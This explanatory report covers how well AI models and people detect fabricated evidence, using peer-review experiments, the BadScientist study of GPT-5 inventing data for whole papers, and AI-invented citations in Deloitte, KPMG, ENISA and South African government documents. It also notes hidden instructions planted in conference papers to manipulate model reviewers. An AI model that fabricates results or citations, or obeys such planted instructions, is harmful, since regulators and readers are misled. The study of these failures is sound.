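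Existing detectors of machine-written text also struggle with text that people and models produced together. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier study in which detectors often labeled human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished the wording. At a large conference, even a low false-positive rate would produce hundreds of false accusations. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that institutions differ on whether they permit this kind of polishing. Detectors must also work on text from new models, a problem that *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines.

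Searching for errors is more useful, but an invented log may not contain any. A model can keep every recorded time below 2 seconds and calculate the average correctly, while a real technician may mistype a reading.

### How well models find errors

Researchers usually measure error detection by planting known errors in real documents. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Some errors were subtle, such as a changed second decimal, and others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

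The results depended on the model and the prompt. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. With detailed instructions, it found 51% and GPT-5.5 found 81%. A statement that "an AI system reviewed this document" therefore means little unless it names the model and gives its instructions.

Access to tools helps a model find errors only if the model uses them. Claude Code, a programming agent, could have downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics preprints but never did, and it found 27% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, has to fetch the cited papers, and it found 47%.

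For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags for mathematical errors were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of flags, not false-positive rates.

Models are particularly bad at noticing omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The equivalent in the pump report would be an unreported slow run. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but there could be many, since GPT-5.5 made at least 50 comments per paper.

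A second reviewer can find more errors, especially if it is a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A review by the same model in a fresh session was not significantly better than one in the original conversation. One fresh-session review and one review by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

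Judging whether an experiment can support its conclusion is a harder task. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with a deliberate flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. To succeed on a pair, a model had to pick the sounder design twice, with their order swapped the second time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for models, so this score understates its performance on ordinary cases.

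Specific detail, disclosure of a flaw and adherence to common practice can mislead a reviewer. In their wrong answers, models sometimes chose the flawed design for these reasons. One model chose a design that leaked information to the system under test, partly because the design disclosed the leak. A fabricated report can easily include the same kind of detail and disclosure.

Reviewers detect flaws better when they can see the records of the work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a model look for methodological flaws in papers by automated research systems, such as choosing which experiments to report by their results on the test data. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. These were flaws in real experiments, but invented experiments pose the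 same problem, because the finished paper leaves out the records that would expose them.

### BadScientist: papers without experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice invented evidence. GPT-5 wrote complete papers on 25 AI topics without running any experiments, making up the data and presenting them in figures and tables. Each paper used one of five presentation strategies or all five together, with about 100 papers for each of the six setups.

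Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored every paper. To set realistic thresholds, Jiang and colleagues had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the strict threshold, an average score of 7, to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real submissions that reached the looser threshold, 6.67, had at least an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

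| Presentation strategy | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim an extraordinary improvement over the best rival | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compare only with convenient rivals | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics, such as precise p-values and error bars | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the wording, cross-references and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
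| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Papers using even the least successful strategy passed the strict threshold about as often as real submissions. Elaborate statistics was the strategy closest to a fabricated test log, and more than half of the papers that used it passed. But the experiment included no invented papers that used no strategy, so it doesn't show how much each strategy contributed.

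The models often recommended acceptance despite their own concerns. When o3 questioned the integrity of a paper with elaborate statistics, it gave the paper an acceptance-level score 52% of the time. In the other setups, it did so 26% to 41% of the time. For o4-mini the rate reached 100% in three setups, but it raised so few concerns that these results are based on a handful of papers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. A regulator could refuse to approve the pump until somebody has resolved every integrity concern.

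Jiang and colleagues then added an explicit integrity check to the review instructions and tested it on 50 fabricated and 50 real papers. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, so at least 36 of the real papers drew one. Acceptance under the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%, which Jiang and colleagues call paradoxical. These acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show whether the models accepted more of the fabricated ones.

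Each model also had to judge whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, either as part of a review or as its only task.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers caught | Real papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with a review | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3, detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini, with a review | 0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0% | 0% |
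| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

The result in the first row is the best known and has the highest accuracy, 67%. It is based on only about 50 papers of each kind, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 59%.

### What a flag is worth

As with the manufacturer's 1,000 test logs, the value of a flag depends on how common fabrication is. If p is the share of documents that are fabricated, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged documents that are fabricated is

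pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The next table applies o3's rates, 81.6% and 44.9%, to 10,000 documents.

| Documents that are fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Genuine and flagged | Flagged documents that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 4,445 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 816 | 4,041 | 16.8% |
| 50% | 4,080 | 2,245 | 64.5% |

The last row has the same mix as the experiment. In the first row, a regulator would have to investigate about 55 flagged documents to find one fabrication. At that base rate, a detector that catches 81.6% of fabrications would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right.

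In the first row, a flagged document is still about five times as likely to be fabricated as a cleared one. The detector clears about 5,473 documents, of which 18 (0.3%) are fabricated. A flag could therefore help a regulator decide which files to open first, but it wouldn't justify accusing anyone. Nobody knows the actual share of engineering documents that are fabricated, so nobody can calculate the probability that the pump report is fabricated if the detector flags it.

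### Newer models and fabricated papers

The models that reviewed the BadScientist papers are old, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The few newer cases show mixed results.

In an encouraging test, *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce an absurd paper that claimed to recover how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity. The fake paper had professional figures, a theorem and 35 references to real papers. A fresh session of the same model rated it 2 out of 10 and recommended a strong rejection. The session identified that the results had no error bars, that the link to the code didn't work, and that the paper wrongly cited three studies as recent confirmation.

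The test used a single paper whose central idea was wrong, so the model could reject it without deciding whether the experiments had taken place. A sensible paper with an invented log would be a harder test. The writer also didn't submit any real papers, so the test provides no false-positive rate.

In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, agents had to review a manuscript whose experimental results all ended in the same decimal digit, a strong sign of invented data. Most found minor problems but missed the repeated digit. Only Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 noticed it, and the same model missed it when running in another agent program, Hermes. One task isn't enough to establish a detection rate, but a short program that counts final digits would have exposed the pattern every time.

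### Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an October 2025 conference combined several kinds of review to handle 253 complete submissions, each with an AI system as its main author.

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6.
2. A human expert reviewed each of the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews.
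3. A program searched the web for every reference, and another looked for hidden instructions aimed at the model reviewers.
4. The organizers considered the human and machine reviews and accepted 48 papers.

Human and machine reviewers found different problems. The models detected contradictions within papers, such as a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favorable results. Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5.

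The reference check flagged at least one reference in 142 papers and none in the other 111. Some of the 142 were probably false alarms, given how often citation-checking tools flag genuine references. The search for hidden instructions found two papers with instructions meant to manipulate the reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

The conference is a good example of how to divide the work between human and machine reviewers, but it doesn't show how many fabrications they would catch together. Nobody knew in advance which papers contained invented results, and the human experts saw only papers that the models had already rated highly.

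### Human reviewers

Human experts also miss invented evidence. The 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references had all passed peer review, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that some ICLR 2026 submissions with such references received scores of 8 out of 10 from reviewers. Many of these reviewers presumably never looked up the references, so the cases show what ordinary peer review misses, not what an expert could find. They also don't give a detection rate, because no one counted the invented references that reviewers caught.

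Invented numbers are harder to check than invented references because there is no catalogue of real ones. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested three doctoral students in computer science on 25 result tables from real papers and 25 that GPT-4o had apparently made up. Their AUC was 0.66, which means they would find a randomly chosen invented table more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The students saw the tables without the surrounding papers, and three people are too few for a precise estimate.

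Huang and colleagues also built a program for this task. It separates a table's headings and labels from its digits and uses a language model to measure how unusual each part is. In invented tables, the headings look conventional but the digits tend to be unusual by comparison. The program also checks properties such as whether differences between neighboring values recur consistently. It was trained on papers by GPT-4o, and its AUC was 0.987 on papers by that model and 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2.

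The result is promising, but all the invented tables came from machine-written papers and all the real ones from papers by people. The test therefore doesn't show whether the program would accept real results that a model had put into a table. The test also covered only papers on language processing, so the program would need new training data before anyone used it on pump tests.

*FARS* (2026) gave human reviewers much more evidence to check. It describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers on AI, and the system's developers gave volunteer experts the code, logs and raw outputs behind each one. The experts reviewed 140 papers and flagged integrity problems in 39. In 21 of the 282 reviews, they described results that were fabricated or that they couldn't verify, and in 22 they described methods or comparisons that didn't match the actual work.

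The developers conclude that such reviews reliably expose these failures. The study can't establish this, because it had no list of the actual fabrications and no comparison group of experts working without the records. The 39 papers received 47 flags, so at most eight were flagged by more than one reviewer. The overlap is low partly because some papers had only one reviewer, but it may also mean that individual experts miss many of the failures.

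People who work with a model may also defer to it. In 210 of the FARS reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model, mostly to polish the wording or summarize. A summary that didn't mention a missing log could lead a reviewer to overlook its absence, but the study didn't measure this. An experiment could give reviewers a model's wrong verdict on a document with a planted fabrication, then test whether feedback or payment for correct answers makes them check more carefully. No published study seems to have done this with engineering or safety documents.

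No published study seems to measure how often engineers, auditors or safety assessors detect invented or hollow evidence. The closest example is the hazard analysis in which annotators trained in the method approved 22 scenarios about unrelated systems. Professional assessors may do better than conference reviewers because they can demand records and visit laboratories, or worse because they see far more paperwork. The evidence from scientific papers can help in deciding how to organize a review, but not in predicting how many fabrications an assessor would catch.

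### Which checks to do first

The findings support an order that starts with the cheapest checks.

1. **Mechanical checks.** Look up the references, recompute the hashes, recheck the proofs and compare any agent's report with its trace. These checks take little time, and most of them don't depend on how convincing the document looks. The regulator should also request the raw data, logs and code at this stage, since reviewers find more with them.
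2. **Random deep checks.** Trace a sample of load-bearing claims, meaning those that the conclusion depends on, back to the original evidence.
3. **Re-running.** Repeat some of the tests or calculations.

A model can help before the deep checks begin, and at little cost. GPT-5.5 found Litvak's planted errors for about four cents each. The model's comments can add claims to the list for checking, but no claim should be removed because the model's review was favorable. Because models overlook omissions, an engineer should separately write down what the file ought to contain, such as tests at 30 °C.

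Random selection matters because fabricated claims can look at least as good as genuine ones. If reviewers check only what looks suspicious, they will miss fabrications with convincing detail. If they announce their selection in advance, the manufacturer can prepare those claims and neglect the rest.

Suppose the pump file contains 60 load-bearing claims, of which k have no real support. If a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad claim is

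C(60 − k, n) / C(60, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six bad claims, ten checks would miss all of them 32% of the time, while 23 checks would do so less than 5% of the time. The next table shows how many checks give at least a 95% chance of finding one or more bad claims, both for this file and for a very large file with the same share of bad claims.

| Bad claims among the 60 | Checks needed | Checks needed in a very large file |
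|---|---|---|
| 12 (20%) | 12 | 14 |
| 6 (10%) | 23 | 29 |
| 3 (5%) | 38 | 59 |
| 1 (1.7%) | 57 | 179 |

For a very large file, the formula simplifies to n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of bad claims.

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread fabrication but poor at finding a single bad claim. If only one of the 60 claims is bad, a reviewer who checks 23 of them has a 38% chance of finding it. The reviewer should always check the few claims that could kill a patient if wrong, such as the stopping time, and sample from the rest.

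The calculation assumes that a deep check always exposes a bad claim. If it does so only 70% of the time, the number of checks needed for a very large file with 10% bad claims rises from 29 to 42. If several claims depend on the same log, the reviewer can check the log once and count all of them as checked.

If the sample contains an invented item, the reviewer should stop sampling and treat the whole file as unverified. Inventions tend to occur together, as the audit of language-processing papers found with references, so correcting only that item would leave the others in place.

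Re-running the tests comes last because it costs the most, but it can provide evidence that reading can't. The regulator doesn't have to repeat all 20 runs. A few runs on a pump it chooses, some at 22 °C and some at 30 °C, could reveal a pump that takes 2.31 seconds to stop. If the log was invented but the pump works, the new times may look much like the old ones and the invention may go unnoticed, but the regulator would at least have some real measurements.

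## Who answers for a document that a model wrote

Before the pump file reaches a regulator, someone at the manufacturer has to sign it. Readers take the signature as evidence that a competent person checked the work, so it needs the same scrutiny as a test log or a proof. Cryptography can show whose key signed a file, but not what the key's owner did before signing.

### What a signature attests

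| Signature | What the signer attests | How it becomes hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Professional engineer's seal | The engineer directed the work and takes responsibility for its technical decisions | The engineer seals finished drawings after a quick look |
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor gathered enough evidence to be reasonably sure that the accounts contain no material misstatement | The auditor accepts management's summary without testing it |
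| Quality release of a medicine in the EU | A Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made and tested the batch as its license and the manufacturing rules require | The Qualified Person relies on a batch record that nobody compared with the laboratory data |

None of these signatures means that the signer checked everything. A signature is genuine if the signer would have withheld it after finding serious problems. An auditor, for example, examines only a sample of transactions, but bad results in that sample would change the opinion. One clue to whether a signature is genuine is how often the signer sends documents back. An engineer who has approved 400 model-written reports without returning any may have stopped checking, although it is also possible that all 400 were good.

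### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered two documents, one of which was a "Statement of Assurance".

The other document, a 237-page report, cited a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford on a subject outside her field. Her colleague Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had never heard of the book and alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025). According to the journalist's questions, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, Crawford had confirmed that neither of the two books cited under her name existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently didn't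 exist either, and a real article by Terry Carney appeared under a false title. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge considered this more serious than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

Deloitte admitted in a letter of September 2, 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, that AI tools had introduced errors into the citations. Its staff had used the tools just before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had been trained to compare AI output with the sources, but their review corrected only some of the errors. When the Associated Press asked in October whether AI had caused the errors, Deloitte didn't answer. A week later its chief executive apologized, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and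 oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte repaid the final installment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. In December, the government was still reviewing whether to keep the firm on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. That is plausible for the findings based on its analysis of the system's code, because that analysis didn't depend on law books. But Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* says Rudge noticed that the revised report often replaced one false reference with several new ones. This suggests that some claims were never based on a particular source. Fortune (2025) reported a similar dispute in Canada, where Deloitte stood by the recommendations of a health report with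 false citations.

### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations and judged five accurate. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had errors in the title or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero also checked whether the likely sources supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this result.

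| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate citations supported their claims no more often than the faulty ones, although five are too few for a reliable comparison. One source for a claim about AI agents described human agents. Another was a railway company's press release from 2019, years before companies could buy AI agents.

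Two companies described in the report rejected KPMG's account of them. UBS called it "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called it "not accurate", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. KPMG withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

The errors are well documented, but the use of AI to write the report is still an allegation. GPTZero infers AI use from the pattern of errors, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase almost every title. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

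### ENISA and the South African documents

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with false sources in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious when links didn't work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Although web pages often move, some of these addresses had probably never existed. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page but contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The researchers concluded that AI had invented the sources, but ENISA admitted only "human errors" and said that it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions".

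South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on April 10, 2026. The news outlet News24 found that some of the draft's sources were fictitious. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, reports that at least six of the 67 academic citations were fabricated. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on April 26. In his statement, reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he confirmed that the sources were fictitious and called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation". The department later blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two people while it investigated, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*.

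News24 also checked a white paper on immigration that the South African cabinet had approved on April 3, and found that 102 of its 148 references were fake (Bettencourt, 2026, *Home Affairs Chops Bosses for Fake AI Policy Research*). The Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials and hired law firms to run the disciplinary process and to review every policy document it had produced since November 30, 2022 (Department of Home Affairs, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI “hallucinations”*).

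Home Affairs insisted that the text of the white paper was unaffected. TechCentral reports that the department's first review suggested someone had generated the reference list afterward and attached it, since the text didn't cite any of the suspect references. If so, the policy didn't rely on those references, and removing them doesn't weaken it. But it's still unclear what evidence supports the policy.

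Outsiders found the errors in all of these documents after the organizations had approved them, which was possible because the documents were public. A pump manufacturer's safety file is usually confidential, so no welfare lawyer or journalist will read it. These cases also don't show how often sign-off fails, because nobody hears about the false references that reviewers remove before approval.

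### Medicines: the EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's rules for manufacturing medicines would cover the drug in the pump but not the pump itself. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, the first part of those rules devoted to AI. The draft barred language models and other generative AI from critical applications, such as those that affect patient safety. Companies could still use them for less critical work if trained staff were responsible for the output.

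Many companies and industry groups objected to banning a whole technology and wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing. Its *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the ban and scheduled a workshop on it for June 30 and July 1, 2026. The consulting firm IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that no final version had replaced the draft by August, and its guide to the annex still described it as a draft on October 19.

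Until a final version takes effect, companies have to follow the existing rules for computer systems, which apply to any technology. Regulators can already act against misuse. In April 2026, according to Scilife, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a manufacturer a warning letter that included a section on inappropriate use of AI.

### Engineers: responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, which excludes reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them. An engineer who asks a model for a complete pump specification and then reads it through comes close to this kind of review.

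The society's ethics board considered AI in Case 24-02, about a fictional engineer who used it to draft a report and design documents. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly but only skimmed the design documents, which lacked important safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design, though it didn't object to using AI for drafting. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. The board's opinions are advisory, and state licensing boards set the binding rules.

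### Nuclear licensing documents

An application to build a nuclear reactor can run to thousands of pages. In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports for these applications. The developers argue that engineers spend much of their time finding and reformatting existing material. A model could assemble the draft, and people would review and correct it.

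The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes this in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that treating licensing as slow paperwork misses its purpose, which is to reason about safety. It also warns that small errors in generated documents can be hard to notice and have serious consequences. Time pressure adds to the concern, since a May 2025 presidential order told the US nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

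The strength of each argument depends on the passage. If a model copies a pipe's pressure rating from a test report and links to the page, a reviewer can check it in a minute. But if engineers write their own explanation of why a loss of cooling is tolerable, they may discover in writing it that the loss isn't tolerable. There seem to be no public figures on how often model-written licensing documents contain errors of either kind.

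Legal responsibility is clearer. US regulations require applicants to submit information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and they make no exception for text written by a model.

### Disclosure, verification and evidence

After the Deloitte case, the Department of Finance changed its contract templates for consultants. Suppliers that want to use AI must state which systems they will use and how. They may use only approved systems, and they must check the output and keep detailed records. According to the Oberon Review, the government also planned a clause to hold suppliers fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. The templates combine parts of three remedies, each of which lets people check something different.

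| Remedy | What the reader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Which tools the supplier declared, and for which tasks | Whether the list is complete, and whether the document is right |
| Verification by a named person | Who accepted responsibility, and whether that person is qualified | What the person checked, and how carefully |
| Delivery of the underlying evidence | Whether the sources, raw data and logs support the claims | Whether the evidence is genuine, and what the supplier left out |

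Disclosure has a poor record. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI, and none of the papers at four computing conferences with a disclosure rule declared using AI for references. Even a true disclosure can omit relevant AI use. When Deloitte listed the changes in its revised report, it mentioned a new note about the AI that the department had approved for analyzing code, but no note about the tools that had completed the citations. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because a reviewer who knows that a model formatted the references will check them first, and a false declaration gives the client grounds for a claim.

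Whether a named verifier catches errors depends on how that person checks the document. Deloitte's trained reviewers missed several references that a library catalogue would have exposed, and reviewers who work with a model may also defer to it. Lawyers sign their court filings personally, and judges have fined them for citing invented cases since 2023, but such citations have kept appearing. Nobody seems to have compared similar documents with and without a named verifier, so it isn't known how many errors requiring one prevents.

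*From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) shows how a document can satisfy a checklist and still be unusable. In the study, five models wrote 400 digital battery passports, records of a battery's materials that EU rules will require. The models almost always included the required fields, but only 253 of the passports (63.2%) had the prescribed file structure, and only 13 (3.2%) passed a program that also checked whether their parts were consistent. Someone who checked only for the required fields would have approved nearly all of them. Three of the models were small and a fourth was old, so current ones may do better. The program tested only the form, so a passport with an invented figure for recycled content could have passed.

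Having suppliers deliver the evidence has the best support, though the support is indirect. In the earlier test on papers by automated research systems, a model found flaws more reliably when it also had the logs and code. In the Deloitte case, asking for copies of the cited pages would have exposed the two books immediately. Suppliers who object that their data are confidential can often show them to a regulator without publishing them. A dishonest supplier can still invent the evidence, although raw sensor data from 20 runs are harder to fake than a sentence about them.

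### When nobody has time to check

Making the signer liable takes little effort from a regulator and gives the signer a reason to be careful. One objection is that liability can't help if a model produces documents faster than anyone can read them.

A simple calculation shows how much checking a penalty can pay for. Let p be the chance that an unchecked document contains a serious fabrication, d the chance that someone exposes it, and L the resulting loss. A firm that considers only money, and whose checks find every fabrication, will check if the cost c is less than the expected loss:

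c < p × d × L.

If L is Deloitte's repayment of A$97,587, p is 20% and d is 10%, the expected loss is about A$1,950. That would pay for 13 hours of checking at A$150 an hour, or a little over three minutes per page for a 237-page report. Damage to the firm's reputation makes the real loss larger, but d may be well below 10% for a confidential document.

A larger penalty justifies spending more hours on checks, but it doesn't give the engineer more time. Suppose a pump manufacturer's only safety engineer receives ten model-written files a week and each needs 23 hour-long deep checks, for a total of 230 hours of work. The engineer can refuse to sign most of the files, or sign them unread and hope they are sound. If the engineer would be fired for refusing, a heavier personal penalty mainly determines who gets the blame.

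Liability alone is therefore not enough, as the objection says, but it can still help if it falls on whoever controls the workload. A company that has to pay for false documents can hire more engineers, automate the mechanical checks, or produce fewer and shorter files. Suspending the officials who drafted a policy does none of this, although Home Affairs also promised to build AI checks into its approval process.

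A regulator can also ask engineers to state what they checked when they sign. Instead of approving a whole pump file, an engineer could write, "I read clause 7.4, watched runs 3 and 11, and did not review the proof." The regulator could check that statement against the laboratory's records and would know to have someone else examine the proof. An engineer who had no time to check anything would have to say so.
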